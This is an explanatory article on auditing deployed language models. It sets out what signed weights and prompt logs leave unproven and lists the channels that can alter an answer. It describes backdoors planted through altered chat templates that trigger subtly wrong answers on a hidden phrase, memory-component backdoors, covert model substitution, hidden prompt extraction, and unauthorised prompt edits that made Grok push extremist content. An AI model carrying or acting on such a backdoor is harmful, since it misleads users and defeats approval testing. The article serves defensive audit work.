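# What verified weights and logged prompts leave unproven about a deployed AI system

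## What a weight check and a prompt log show

A large language model is a program that continues text. Most of it is a large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer produces in training and saves to files. An organisation that offers a model to customers or staff runs it inside a serving stack, which is the software and hardware that turn a request into model input, run the model and return the answer.

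An organisation that deploys an AI system can produce two records as evidence that the system is what it claims. A weight check compares the model files on the server with a fingerprint published by the developer. A prompt log records the text sent to the model and the text that came back. An auditor with both records knows that the right file was on the server and roughly what the user asked. The auditor still doesn't know what the model computed on when it gave a particular answer, because much happens between the question and the reply.

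### One request, step by step

Suppose an insurer's customer types "Does my policy cover hail?" into a help window. The application puts the insurer's standing instructions to the model in a system message and the question in a user message. It sends both to the server as a structured list, with each message labeled by role.

A model reads a single sequence, so the server runs a chat template, a small program that turns the list of messages into that sequence and adds markers for who is speaking. Templates differ between models. *Chat templates*, documentation from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, shows the same short conversation formatted for two models. Mistral-7B-Instruct needs a marker at each end of a user message, while Zephyr-7B needs a label for each speaker. Either model performs far worse with the wrong markers.

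A tokenizer then splits the sequence into tokens, which are numbered pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. The hail question might become six tokens, one for each of its five words and one for the question mark. In vLLM, an open-source serving engine, this happens inside the server, according to a description of the engine by Ubicloud, a cloud company. The application normally sends and receives only text.

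The tokens pass through what Modular's *How does an LLM work?* describes as a stack of Transformer layers built around attention. In each layer the model computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and mixes their values according to how well they match. For token $i$, one attention unit computes

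$$a_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_i K_{\le i}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V_{\le i}$$

where $q_i$ is the query, $K_{\le i}$ and $V_{\le i}$ hold the keys and values up to that point, and $d$ is the length of a key. Later tokens cannot affect the keys and values of earlier ones, so the engine computes these once and keeps them in the KV cache. Baseten, which sells model serving, splits the work into two phases on this basis. Prefill processes the whole input and fills the cache. Decode then produces the answer one token at a time and consults the cache at every step.

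Each decode step ends in logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. A sampler picks from them. Greedy sampling takes the highest score; otherwise the sampler draws at random, giving token $j$ the probability

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/\tau}}$$

where $z_j$ is its logit and $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting that makes the draw more or less adventurous. The engine appends the chosen token and runs the model again, until it reaches a stop marker or a length limit. The server turns the tokens back into text, perhaps passes the text through a filter, and the customer reads an answer about hail.

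The weights in this computation may not be the ones the developer released. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a base model's behaviour. The common method, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one, so that $W$ becomes $W + BA$. Quantization stores or computes numbers at lower precision to save memory and time. For instance, it can replace each weight with a code of a few bits and use one scale for a whole block of weights. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, start from the common situation in which developers sign the full-precision weights but many users run a quantized copy that somebody else made.

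### What a hash and a signature establish

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 takes a file of any size and returns a short number, the digest. Changing a single bit of the file gives an unrelated digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. Fisa (2026), in *Caleta*, presents a program that supervises the open-source engine llama.cpp and refuses to start it unless the model file $a$ has the declared length $b$ and the declared digest $h$:

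$$|a| = b \;\wedge\; \mathrm{SHA256}(a) = h$$

A matching digest shows that the file contains the expected bytes but, as Fisa points out, not who supplied the expected value. An attacker who can replace both the file and the digest next to it will pass the check.

Digital signatures deal with that. The developer signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key's holder signed exactly this content. Since a model is a directory of files, the developer signs a manifest that lists each file with its hash. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that can put weights, configuration files and tokenizers under a single signature. The signature is a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model.

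The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of a library for signing models in April 2025, with Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends signing a model during training and checking the signature each time someone uses it. The library accepts ordinary keys and certificates, but by default it uses Sigstore, a set of signing services that lets developers sign without having to protect a long-lived private key.

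Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how a training job signs a model. The job identifies itself or its developer to Sigstore's certificate authority with a token from OpenID Connect, a standard for proving identity online. The authority returns a certificate bound to that identity and valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public transparency log, where a company can look for signatures in its name that it did not authorise. The job then uploads the certificate with the model and proof of the log entry, so a user can verify the signature long after the certificate has expired.

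*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), has the verifier first decide which identities to trust. The verifier then validates the signature, reads the expected hashes from the manifest, and compares them with hashes recomputed from the files on disk. A verifier may check only the files it uses, which makes sense when a hub offers one model in several formats, so an auditor who hears "the signature verified" should ask which files the check covered.

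A valid signature proves that, at the moment of the check, the files on the disk were byte-for-byte identical to those the named identity had signed. If somebody tampered with the weights before the developer signed them, the signature covers the tampered weights. CoSAI therefore wants developers to sign as early as possible, since an insider could alter a model between the end of training and publication.

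A weight check also can't show that the weights stayed the same afterward. *BadEngram* (2026), a paper on planting backdoors in a model's memory components, includes a verifier that authenticates the manifest and rejects missing, extra or modified files. The verifier caught the paper's own tampering, but according to the paper it cannot detect changes made at runtime after verification. CoSAI advises running the check immediately before loading the model into memory. This shortens the gap, but someone can still replace the file between the check and the load. Fisa describes this race as unsolved in Caleta.

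Google described the library more broadly in April 2025, as a way to verify that the model an application uses is the one its developers created. That holds if the application loads the files it has just checked and changes nothing afterwards, but checking the signature does not test either condition.

A developer can also sign statements about a model, such as what data it was trained on or how it scored on a test. The signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has edited it since, but readers still have to trust the signer that it is true.

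### What a prompt log holds

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, gives a fair picture of a typical log in its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. Each entry describes one call to a language model as the client made it. The fields include the requested model, the model name returned, the temperature and other sampling settings, any random seed, the length limit, and the number of tokens in and out. The entry also records how many input tokens the provider served from a cache, but it doesn't include token IDs.

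Under the specification, instrumentation should leave messages (instructions, inputs and outputs) out of the log unless the operator turns them on, because they are sensitive and bulky. OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples* shows an entry with messages turned on, in which a system message ("You are a helpful bot") and a user's request for a joke appear as structured text, each with its role. Even then, the software may filter or truncate messages, and the operator's own code may modify them before they are stored, in which case the log keeps the modified version.

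What a prompt log contains depends on where the logger runs. The insurer's application might look up the customer's policy and paste two paragraphs of it above the question. The logger records those paragraphs only if it runs after this step; otherwise it records just the five-word question. A gateway further along might remove the customer's name or add a safety instruction, and a log in the application would show neither change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording the prompt, the retrieved context, the prompt template and the model configuration, because each response depends on all four. Many logs contain less than that. An auditor can check what a given system's log could miss by finding the line of code that writes the entry and listing what runs after it.

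The same problem arises when people train models on recorded conversations, because they need the exact tokens the model saw. "A chat log is not an exact policy record", according to *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for office work ("policy" here means the model in training). It gives three reasons: converting tokens to text and back can produce different token IDs, a template can render earlier messages differently on a later turn, and the surrounding program can leave out internal content. Its remedy is a proxy at the model's boundary that stores the token IDs.

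### Artifact integrity and runtime integrity

A weight check tests artifact integrity, which means that the model files are bit for bit the ones that the developer published or the organisation approved. An auditor asking about the hail answer wants to establish runtime integrity, which means that the computation behind that answer used the declared inputs, weights, code and settings, and nothing else. Runtime integrity doesn't guarantee quality, because a server can have it while running a bad model.

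*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) makes a related distinction between verifiability, which is whether people can check that an artifact is what its producer claims, and observability, which is whether they can detect a change in a running system's behaviour and trace it to a component. It finds both lacking in current practice. Observability is a weaker requirement than runtime integrity because it covers only changes that someone could notice, and a single altered answer may look ordinary.

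The difference is easier to see with the whole computation written out. Let $T$ be the input tokens and $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ the tokens of the answer. At step $k$ the engine computes logits and then chooses a token:

$$z_k = f_C(W,\; T,\; y_{<k},\; S,\; P), \qquad y_k = g_C(z_k,\; P,\; R)$$

Here $W$ is the weights in memory, $S$ the stored state from earlier computation, $C$ the code together with the machine it runs on, $P$ the settings and $R$ the randomness. Over all steps, the answer is

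$$y = F(W, T, S, C, P, R)$$

Each chosen token becomes input to the next step, so a small early difference can change the rest of the answer. The weight check and the prompt log only partly determine the six arguments.

| Argument | Weight check | Prompt log |
|---|---|---|
| $W$, weights in memory | The files on disk, at the moment of the check | A model name |
| $T$, input tokens | Tokenizer and template files, if the manifest lists them | Message text, if the operator records it, and a token count |
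| $S$, stored state | Nothing | At most, how many tokens came from a cache |
| $C$, code and machine | Nothing about the serving engine | Nothing beyond names and addresses |
| $P$, settings | Default values in configuration files, if the manifest lists them | The values the client requested |
| $R$, randomness | Nothing | A seed, if the client sent one |

No row is complete. The weight check comes closest, on $W$, but it also depends on the server having loaded the checked files and not changed them. For $P$, the log records the values that the client requested, but the server may have applied others. Such a difference can matter a great deal. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026), raising only the length limit increased one model's score on a mathematics test from 0.08 to 93.18 per cent.

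A seed is also weaker evidence than it looks because, as Verma notes, it does not control small numerical differences caused by the choice of low-level routines, cache use, or the other requests processed in the same batch. These differences can occur even under greedy sampling, where the sampler makes no random draw. To repeat a request exactly, Verma would also keep the cache history, the order and grouping of requests, the random states and an image of the whole software environment.

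### Three provenance gaps

Provenance is a record of where something came from and what happened to it on the way. A provenance gap is a point on the path from request to answer where something can change the answer without changing the auditor's records. The table lists three broad gaps.

A log of the prompt text may not show exactly which tokens the model received. AWS's *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers* shows a template that inserts "You are a helpful assistant." whenever the caller sends no system message, so a log of the hail question alone would omit an instruction the model received. The same text can also be represented by different tokens. A model may generate "hail" as two tokens, "ha" and "il", where the tokenizer would encode it as one. This matters on the next turn of a conversation because, as *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) explains,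 a chat interface receives the conversation as structured text each time and the server rebuilds the tokens.

Even a perfect list of input tokens would leave out some of the data the model uses. Many servers have a prefix cache, which lets a request reuse the KV cache of an earlier request with the same opening tokens. Suppose the model processed the insurer's standing instructions at nine o'clock, an operator changed the adapter at ten, and the server reused the nine o'clock keys and values to answer the hail question at eleven. Every token in the list would be correct, but part of the computation would have used the old adapter's weights.

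Verifying the files on disk still does not prove what the server computed. Suppose the insurer verifies the signed files at 8 a.m. and the server adds an adapter to the weights in memory at 9 a.m. The afternoon's answers then come from a different model, but a second check of the files at 5 p.m. will still pass. The computation can also change when the weights do not. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) notes that a saved model can stay byte-identical while the software that loads it changes, and no check of the model file can reveal that change. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* notes that drivers, system kernels and container images can also alter the arithmetic.

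A server can record what it loaded and how it ran. Caleta, for example, can record digests, arguments and listener settings for each launch. Fisa acknowledges that this record is unsigned and written by the same process it describes. It helps an engineer reproduce a run, but an outsider who doubts the operator needs evidence from another source, such as attestation. An attestation is a signed statement about the code and configuration a machine is running, usually rooted in a hardware key.

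## Listing everything that can influence an answer

Before asking for evidence, an auditor has to decide which claim to audit. A service-level claim describes how a service usually behaves, such as "this service normally runs model M". A request-level claim describes how one answer was produced, such as "this answer came from model M on this input alone". Evidence that is enough to support a service-level claim can provide almost no support for a request-level claim.

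### The claim under audit

In August 2025 a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for a longer context window. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a routine load-balancing change then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, its coding tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some users had many messages misrouted, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server.

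Suppose an auditor had examined $N$ randomly chosen requests with a perfect test while a fraction $\rho$ of requests went wrong. The chance of seeing no bad request is

$$(1-\rho)^N$$

With $\rho = 0.008$ and $N = 200$, that is about 20%. Even finding one would not show whether a particular customer's answer about hail was affected, unless that answer was in the sample.

Real tests are weaker than this because an outsider usually sees only text. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for partial substitution, in which a provider answers some requests with a cheaper model, and calls it "invisible in any single response". The method scores how surprising each response is under the claimed model and counts the outliers in a batch. With 200 requests and 5% substitution, it detected the substitution between 0 and 96% of the time, depending on the substitute and the request settings.

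A claim about a single request needs evidence about that request. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that the stronger, infrastructure-based checks require "per-request runtime visibility" into the provider's serving stack, which outside auditors may not get.

The auditor doesn't have to establish every fact again for every request, though. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, separate settings that can vary between requests, such as the adapter, from those fixed for the lifetime of a worker (one running copy of the serving engine), such as weight precision. An auditor could establish the precision once per worker, but would also need evidence of which worker answered the hail question. Without that link, the evidence about the worker supports only a service-level claim.

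The claim also has to state which variations are allowed. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing audit methods on honest services running the model Qwen3.5-27B in nine legitimate configurations, with different sampling presets, system prompts and number formats. Every method falsely accused the honest service in at least one configuration. With the paper's own behavioural measures, comparing a service with the default configuration alone produced an average false-accusation rate of 23.7% with one batch of tasks and 37.0% with four. The rate rose because a larger sample makes a harmless difference easier to detect. Comparing the service with all the authorised configurations kept the rate at or below 3.9%.

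A wider margin of error around the default would not have fixed this, because some authorised changes moved the model's behaviour further than tampering with the weights did. A usable claim about the hail answer would therefore name the permitted values: model M at 16-bit precision, no adapter, version 12 of the insurer's instructions, temperature 0.2, the customer's question, and no other input.

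### Twelve channels of influence

A request-level claim is false if anything undeclared affected the answer, so the auditor needs a list of everything that could affect it. The table gives a working list of twelve such channels of influence. The developer trains the model, the host runs the serving stack, the integrator builds the application, and the deployer (here the insurer) puts it to use. One company may fill several of these roles.

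| Channel | Who can change it | Would a weight check show the change? | Would a prompt log show the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in use | Developer, host | Yes, if the file differs when checked; no, if the change happens in memory | Only if the model name changes |
| Adapters | Host, integrator | Only if the check covers adapter files, and then not which one a request used | Only if the request names the adapter |
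| Numerical precision and compiled code | Host, suppliers of compilers and drivers | A requantized file, yes; conversion while loading or new compiled code, no | No |
| Hidden instructions | Developer, host, integrator | No | Only if the logger runs after their insertion |
| Template and tokenizer | Developer, host | Yes, if the manifest lists the files and the server uses them | Not in the text; a token count may shift |
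| Retrieved text, tool results and memory | Integrator, deployer, authors of the documents | No | Only if the logger runs after their insertion |
| Truncation and media preprocessing | Integrator, host | Only changes to listed configuration files | Usually not; a token count may shift |
| Cached state | Host, and earlier requests | No | At most, how many tokens came from a cache |
| Changes to activations (the numbers passed between layers) | Host | No | No |
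| Logit and sampling rules | Host, integrator | Only defaults in listed configuration files | Only the values the client requested |
| Routing to another server or model | Host, operator of a gateway | No | Only if the returned model name changes |
| Hardware and batch conditions | Host, and other customers through their traffic | No | No |

Routing can change most of the other rows at once, because the second server may have its own weights, template and cache. A host may have an innocent reason for using that server. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of a busy provider that reroutes requests to a variant fine-tuned on different data.

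Token counts are a weak signal but easy to collect. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) describes a side channel that uses them to detect system prompts added by third-party providers. An unexpectedly high count can reveal the presence of extra text but not its content.

Several rows can change while the model and its inference servers stay the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes in March and April 2026, all of which an audit of only the weights and inference servers would have missed. The company lowered the default reasoning effort, added an instruction to keep answers short, and shipped a bug that repeatedly removed the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation. Some users got worse answers, while the company found that its API and inference layer were unaffected.

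### Two published lists compared

*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) is about hosts that might secretly steer answers toward a political or commercial end. The paper is conceptual, and Camargo does not allege that any major provider does this. Camargo models the behaviour of a deployed system as a function of eight components: the base weights, two kinds of further training, hidden system instructions, retrieved text, changes to activations, logit rules and sampling settings. An auditor of a running system can treat the further training as part of the weights, since training has finished by then.

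*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) starts from a different concern, that a provider will cut costs. The FlashProve-Next system proves individual answers cryptographically. It requires the provider to commit to a configuration in advance by publishing a value that fixes the configuration without revealing it.

| Channel | Camargo | Song, FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in use | Included | Included, as deployed |
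| Adapters | Not named | No separate entry |
| Precision and compiled code | Serving code, in a proposed attestation | Number formats, computation graph and permitted rounding error |
| Hidden instructions | Included | Included |
| Template and tokenizer | Not named | Included |
| Retrieved text, tool results and memory | Retrieved text | Tool results and hidden history, in each request's private record |
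| Truncation and preprocessing | Not named | Preprocessing; truncation appears in a catalogue of cheats |
| Cached state | Not named | No configuration entry, but reused state remains open to checking |
| Changes to activations | Included | No separate entry |
| Logit and sampling rules | Included | Sampling rule and key, output constraints, stop rules |
| Routing | Not named | In the catalogue of cheats |
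| Hardware and batch conditions | Not named | Only through the permitted rounding error |

Most of the omissions make sense given what each author was worried about. Steering a model's activations saves no money, so a list about cost-cutting has no obvious reason to include it. FlashProve-Next also explicitly excludes small nudges to sampling by a provider that has done the full computation. Its exclusions matter to the insurer too. It does not test whether a tool's output is true, and version 1 does not cover text produced by other models, such as summaries of the model's reasoning.

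Camargo also proposes two records for auditors, which leave out different things. The attestation covers the weights, inference policies, sampler, serving code and time. The deployment manifest covers the weights, system instructions, retrieval, activation changes, logit rules and sampler. A host could edit the system instructions without changing the attestation, unless the measured code contained them, and could replace the serving code without changing the manifest.

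Merging the two authors' lists would help, but nobody could prove the result complete. An auditor can't do it by watching outputs. Camargo shows this with a short argument. Let $P(w)$ be the claimed model's probability for token $w$, and let $Q(w)$ be any other distribution that uses only tokens $P$ allows. Now add $\log\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}$ to each logit. The new probability is proportional to

$$P(w)\cdot\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)} = Q(w)$$

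The claimed model with this adjustment produces exactly the same output distribution as a different model without it. Outputs alone can't distinguish the two, so they can't rule out a channel that nobody thought to list. Access to the code, the weights or the token probabilities narrows the possibilities.

Inspection from the inside is also limited. Song and colleagues built a checker for settings that affect cached state, but they say it evaluates only the candidates someone supplies and is no "discovery oracle" for the rest. A system may also change within a week of a regulator inspecting it. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) point out in *LAAF*, a review of accountability research, that providers update weights, safety layers and system prompts after release, while deployers change document collections and prompt logic.

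The twelve-row list is incomplete too. Anthropic's change to the default reasoning effort doesn't fit neatly into any row, though it could go under hidden instructions or sampling rules, or in a thirteenth row. The list also has no row for a filter that rewrites the answer after the model has finished, which an auditor should add if the claim covers the text the customer received. A coarse record, such as a digest of the whole software image, gives some protection against such omissions. The digest will change if any file in the image changes, including one nobody listed, but it won't cover documents or cached state that arrive later.

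### Four statuses for a channel

Having listed the channels, the auditor can give each one a status:

- Bound to the request by evidence: the auditor can verify that the channel had its declared value when the system produced this answer.
- Checked by sampling: somebody tested a selection of requests and can say how much deviation the test might have missed.
- Asserted by the provider: the provider has stated the value, and the auditor has only that statement.
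- Unchecked: the auditor has neither evidence nor a statement.

A signature doesn't by itself move a channel from asserted to bound. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) describes signed receipts that tie the request a client sent to the response it received. If the provider signs the receipt, it can't later pass off a different response as the original. But Guan states that the receipt doesn't rule out hidden prompts or retrieval, or identify the exact weights or hardware. If the provider added a line naming the weights, that line would still be an assertion, even though it was signed. To bind the weights, the evidence would have to fail verification if the weights were different.

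A sampling result should include a numerical bound. If 200 randomly chosen requests all pass a perfect test, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1.5% of requests deviate, since $(1-0.015)^{200} \approx 0.05$. That may be enough for a service-level claim. For the hail answer, it gives only a probability, which assumes that the provider couldn't recognise the test requests and treat them better.

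*IMMACULATE* (2026) addresses this last problem by having the provider return a commitment to the logits with every response. The auditor reveals which requests were tests and demands proof for them only afterwards, when it is too late for the provider to prepare a special answer. The provider may delete the underlying data after a set period if nobody requests an audit, so anyone who wants to investigate a particular answer has to request one before then.

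Anthropic's statement that its inference layer was unaffected in spring 2026 has the status "asserted by the provider" because outside readers do not have the evidence that was available to Anthropic's engineers. The statement may well be correct, and the status is not an accusation.

### Changing one thing to test a record

To find out whether a record covers a channel, hold everything else fixed, change that channel, and see whether the record changes. Let $c$ be a complete configuration, including the request, and let $c'$ be identical except in one channel. Write $p(c)$ for the token probabilities from which the sampler draws and $\mathrm{rec}(c)$ for the record. The record has a gap if

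$$p(c) \neq p(c') \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{rec}(c) = \mathrm{rec}(c')$$

For instance, the insurer's engineers could send the hail question to a test server twice, adding the sentence "Recommend our premium policy where relevant" to the hidden instructions before the second run. If the probabilities differ and the two log entries match apart from the answer, the log does not cover hidden instructions. Comparing probabilities works better than comparing answers because a random draw can change the answer on its own, and two different computations can produce the same sentence. The engineers should also run the unchanged configuration twice to measure how much the probabilities vary between identical runs.

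Song and colleagues use a version of this test called differential omission testing. Their record is the label under which a shared store files cached state, and they compare the cached numbers instead of token probabilities. They ran a small model on a processor in 32-bit arithmetic so that two runs of the same configuration would match bit for bit. With a label derived mainly from the tokens, the test flagged all five settings they supplied. With a fuller label, it flagged only a position-encoding setting that they had deliberately omitted, and it no longer flagged that setting once they added it to the label.

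Their work also shows why a record should hold the value the system actually used. An engine may accept "auto" as its number format and select the real format when it starts, so two servers launched with identical commands can use different formats. A log of launch commands would pass the test if the engineers changed the command, but fail if they left the command alone and changed whatever determines the automatic choice. Auditors should therefore try more than one way of changing a channel.

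Changing one thing at a time can miss faults that appear only under a combination of conditions. In one case from Anthropic's postmortem, a compiler bug made a token-selection routine return wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. An earlier workaround had been hiding the bug. An engineer who changed the compiled code and tested it at a single batch size could easily have seen no difference.

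The test result also applies to the production system only if that system keeps its records the same way as the test system. A dishonest host could run an accurate logger during the test and write false values afterwards. Passing the test shows that the record can register a change in the channel. To decide whether to believe a particular entry, the auditor also needs to know who wrote it and what evidence ties it to the request.

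## Checking how the logged prompt became the model's input

A prompt log comes closest to establishing $T$, the list of input tokens, but several programs change the logged text before it becomes that list. They add instructions, paste in documents, drop old messages and insert role markers before a tokenizer turns the result into numbers. Some run at companies other than the one that keeps the log.

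### Hidden instructions

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on X, began mentioning a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated things. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* gives questions about HBO's name changes and a baseball player's salary as examples. According to xAI's explanation, which VentureBeat printed, someone had changed the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning to produce a specific response on a political topic, and had circumvented the company's review of prompt changes. An xAI co-founder had blamed another unapproved prompt change in February.

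A weight check would have passed that morning, and a log of users' questions would have looked ordinary. The record of approved prompt changes wouldn't have included this one, because it bypassed approval. If the system had stored a digest of the instructions in use with every request, the digest would have changed at 3:15 to one that matched no approved version.

xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub and to add checks. Then, on the night of 7 July, an update to code upstream of the bot brought back a set of deprecated instructions. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and the update stayed live for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the lines that xAI blamed, including one to match the "tone, context and language" of the post Grok was answering. xAI had identified them through ablations, which means removing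 parts of the instructions and seeing how the answers change.

A public repository contains only the prompt that somebody committed to it. The July text arrived by another route, so the record most certain to contain it is the final input to the model, recorded after all the upstream code had run. The *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from Senator Hickenlooper's office, asked the company which of the checks it had promised in May were in place.

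xAI described the July cause as "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement that Wccftech quotes. This is plausible as a description of what changed. It doesn't follow that the model played no part in the behaviour, since the ablations show that the lines mattered for this model and not that every model would have reacted to them in the same way. Outsiders also have only xAI's account, so its status is "asserted by the provider".

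Hidden instructions can also be a normal part of a product. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) sent OpenAI's GPT-5 only the words "current date" through the developer interface and got the correct date back. Weights can't contain today's date, so something else had supplied it. When he added the system message "speak french", the model gave the same date in French, so his message had not replaced the hidden one. Another user extracted a longer text that set a default level of detail. In *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer posted an even longer one from GPT-5.2, with instructions about tone and emojis. These extracts are weaker evidence than the date, because a model can invent a plausible system prompt.

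The auditor should ask each party that can add instructions to provide their full text as it stood at the time of the request, with its version and the time of its last change. To an outside observer, a mismatch between the logged prompt and the model's input looks like an answer containing a fact, topic or stylistic habit that nothing in the log explains.

### Retrieved text, tool results and summaries

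The July episode later affected Grok again, this time through web search. According to an xAI statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Grok 4 had no surname, so when people asked for one, it searched the web and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme. Even a complete log of the question and the system prompt would have missed the search results that caused the answer.

The auditor should ask for retrieved text and tool results exactly as the software inserted them. A web address or document number isn't enough, because the content may have changed since. Suppose the insurer's log points to a policy document, and the answer quotes a sentence about hail that the current document doesn't contain. Either the document has changed or the sentence came from somewhere else.

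Software can also remove text from a prompt. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that clears old tool results or old reasoning from a conversation before it reaches Claude. If a developer enables it for tool results, by default it starts clearing when the input exceeds 100,000 tokens and keeps the three most recent results. The client still holds the full history, so a log written there will include results that the model no longer received. The API's response lists the edits applied and the number of tokens removed, so an auditor should ask whether the operator kept that list.

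A misuse of this feature caused one of the three Claude Code faults of March and April 2026. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, every later request in those sessions carried an instruction for the API to keep only the latest block of reasoning. Claude kept working without the record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

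| Change in Claude Code, 2026 | In force | Record that would have shown it |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | The effort value in each API request |
| Earlier reasoning discarded on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | The list of applied edits in each response |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | The system prompt, or its digest, stored with each request |

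The middle row assumes that the response field worked then as Anthropic documents it now. An ordinary log might also have contained a clue, because dropping the reasoning made later requests miss the prompt cache, which would have lowered the count of cached tokens. Anthropic believes these misses explain separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast.

The model stayed the same throughout, and checking output quality was a slow way to find the faults. Each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. Anthropic's internal use and evaluations didn't reproduce the problems at first. The brevity instruction had passed several weeks of testing before a wider set of evaluations showed a 3% drop on one of them, for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. By contrast, a log that records the effort value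 shows whether it was "high" or "medium" without any need for a benchmark.

Summaries are harder to audit. Many systems shorten a long conversation by replacing its early part with a summary. In Anthropic's illustration, this reduces about 100,000 tokens to two or three thousand. LiteLLM's *Claude Code* documentation describes a gateway (a program that forwards requests to model providers) that has a separate model write the summary and then inserts it as system text. Part of the input then comes from a model that the weight check may not cover. The auditor needs the summary, the messages it replaced and the name of the model that wrote it. The summary might, for instance, leave out a customer's early statement that the roof was already damaged.

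Sometimes the operator can't read the summary either. OpenAI returns it as an encrypted item that is "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable" and can also contain tool definitions. Anthropic encrypts the reasoning that Claude produces between turns. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API for several 2026 models drops reasoning from an unlinked account and continues without an error. An auditor who resends a saved conversation from an unlinked account could therefore test a different input without realising it. An operator can log an encrypted item and later prove which one it sent, but the auditor has to rely on the provider's claim about what the item contains unless the provider decrypts it for them.

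Memory files, in which a model keeps notes for later sessions, are usually readable. The model may rewrite them at any time, so the auditor should ask for the version that existed when the request ran.

### Template rendering

A structured log can look perfect even when the chat template contains mistakes. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to run Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, on the vLLM engine. In a benchmark of about 4,000 requests, the first vLLM run completed 218 tool calls, in which the model asks to use an outside program, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's own service.

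Two of the three causes were in the rendered prompt. vLLM had silently discarded an option that adds the marker opening the assistant's turn, so the model tended to continue the conversation as plain text. vLLM had also converted empty earlier messages into lists, which the template then printed into the prompt as code. The third cause was an overly strict output parser. After fixes to the template and its configuration, the number of successful calls rose to about a thousand, with no change to the weights. Fireworks AI's *The Benchmark Gap* reports a similar error with Kimi K2.5, in which an empty field reached the model as the word "none".

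Anyone checking this should request the rendered text, along with the template, the engine version and the options the engine passed to the template. Missing turn markers, doubled markers and stray program notation are signs of a mismatch.

A copy of the template will not always be available. For Kimi K3, released in July 2026, a Python program builds the token sequence directly, and vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) explains that vLLM has its own implementations of that program. A signature over Moonshot's model files would not cover those implementations, so the auditor would also have to identify the vLLM version.

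### A template altered on purpose

In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested malicious templates in GGUF, a format that packs quantized weights, tokenizer settings and the chat template into a single file. They changed only the template. When the user's message contained a particular phrase, the altered template added a hidden instruction to give subtly wrong answers. Otherwise, it produced exactly the same prompt as the original.

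Eighteen models from seven families each answered 500 factual questions in each of four conditions, which combined the original or altered template with the presence or absence of the phrase. Average accuracy was 89.6% with the original template and no phrase, and 14.8% with the altered template and the phrase. In the other two conditions, accuracy changed by an average of 1.7 percentage points. One triggered model wrote that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest. A reader without background knowledge would have had no reason to doubt the wrong answer.

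The dormant result is not very surprising, because the model receives a prompt that is identical byte for byte. But it matters a great deal for approval testing, because an organisation could run thousands of questions through the altered file and see normal accuracy as long as none of them contained the phrase.

The effect also held across four inference engines: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Only three of the eighteen models ran on all four, and attack success differed from the llama.cpp result by less than 5% on average. The evidence is still fairly convincing because all four engines execute the template before the model runs. *BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also changed models' answers through the template alone.

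A hash of the whole GGUF file catches such a change only if the reference digest comes from a file with the original template. The template is stored inside the file, so altering it changes the digest. If the insurer has a digest from a trusted party who made the file with the original template, a copy altered on the way to the insurer will fail the check. But if the insurer downloaded the altered file from a public hub, tested it, approved it and recorded its digest, every later check will pass, because the server is running the approved file.

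The second case is realistic, because most GGUF files come from people other than the developer, and the developer may never have published a digest for them. Fogel and colleagues note that these files circulate without signatures or build records. The researchers also uploaded altered files to Hugging Face, and its security scans did not flag them.

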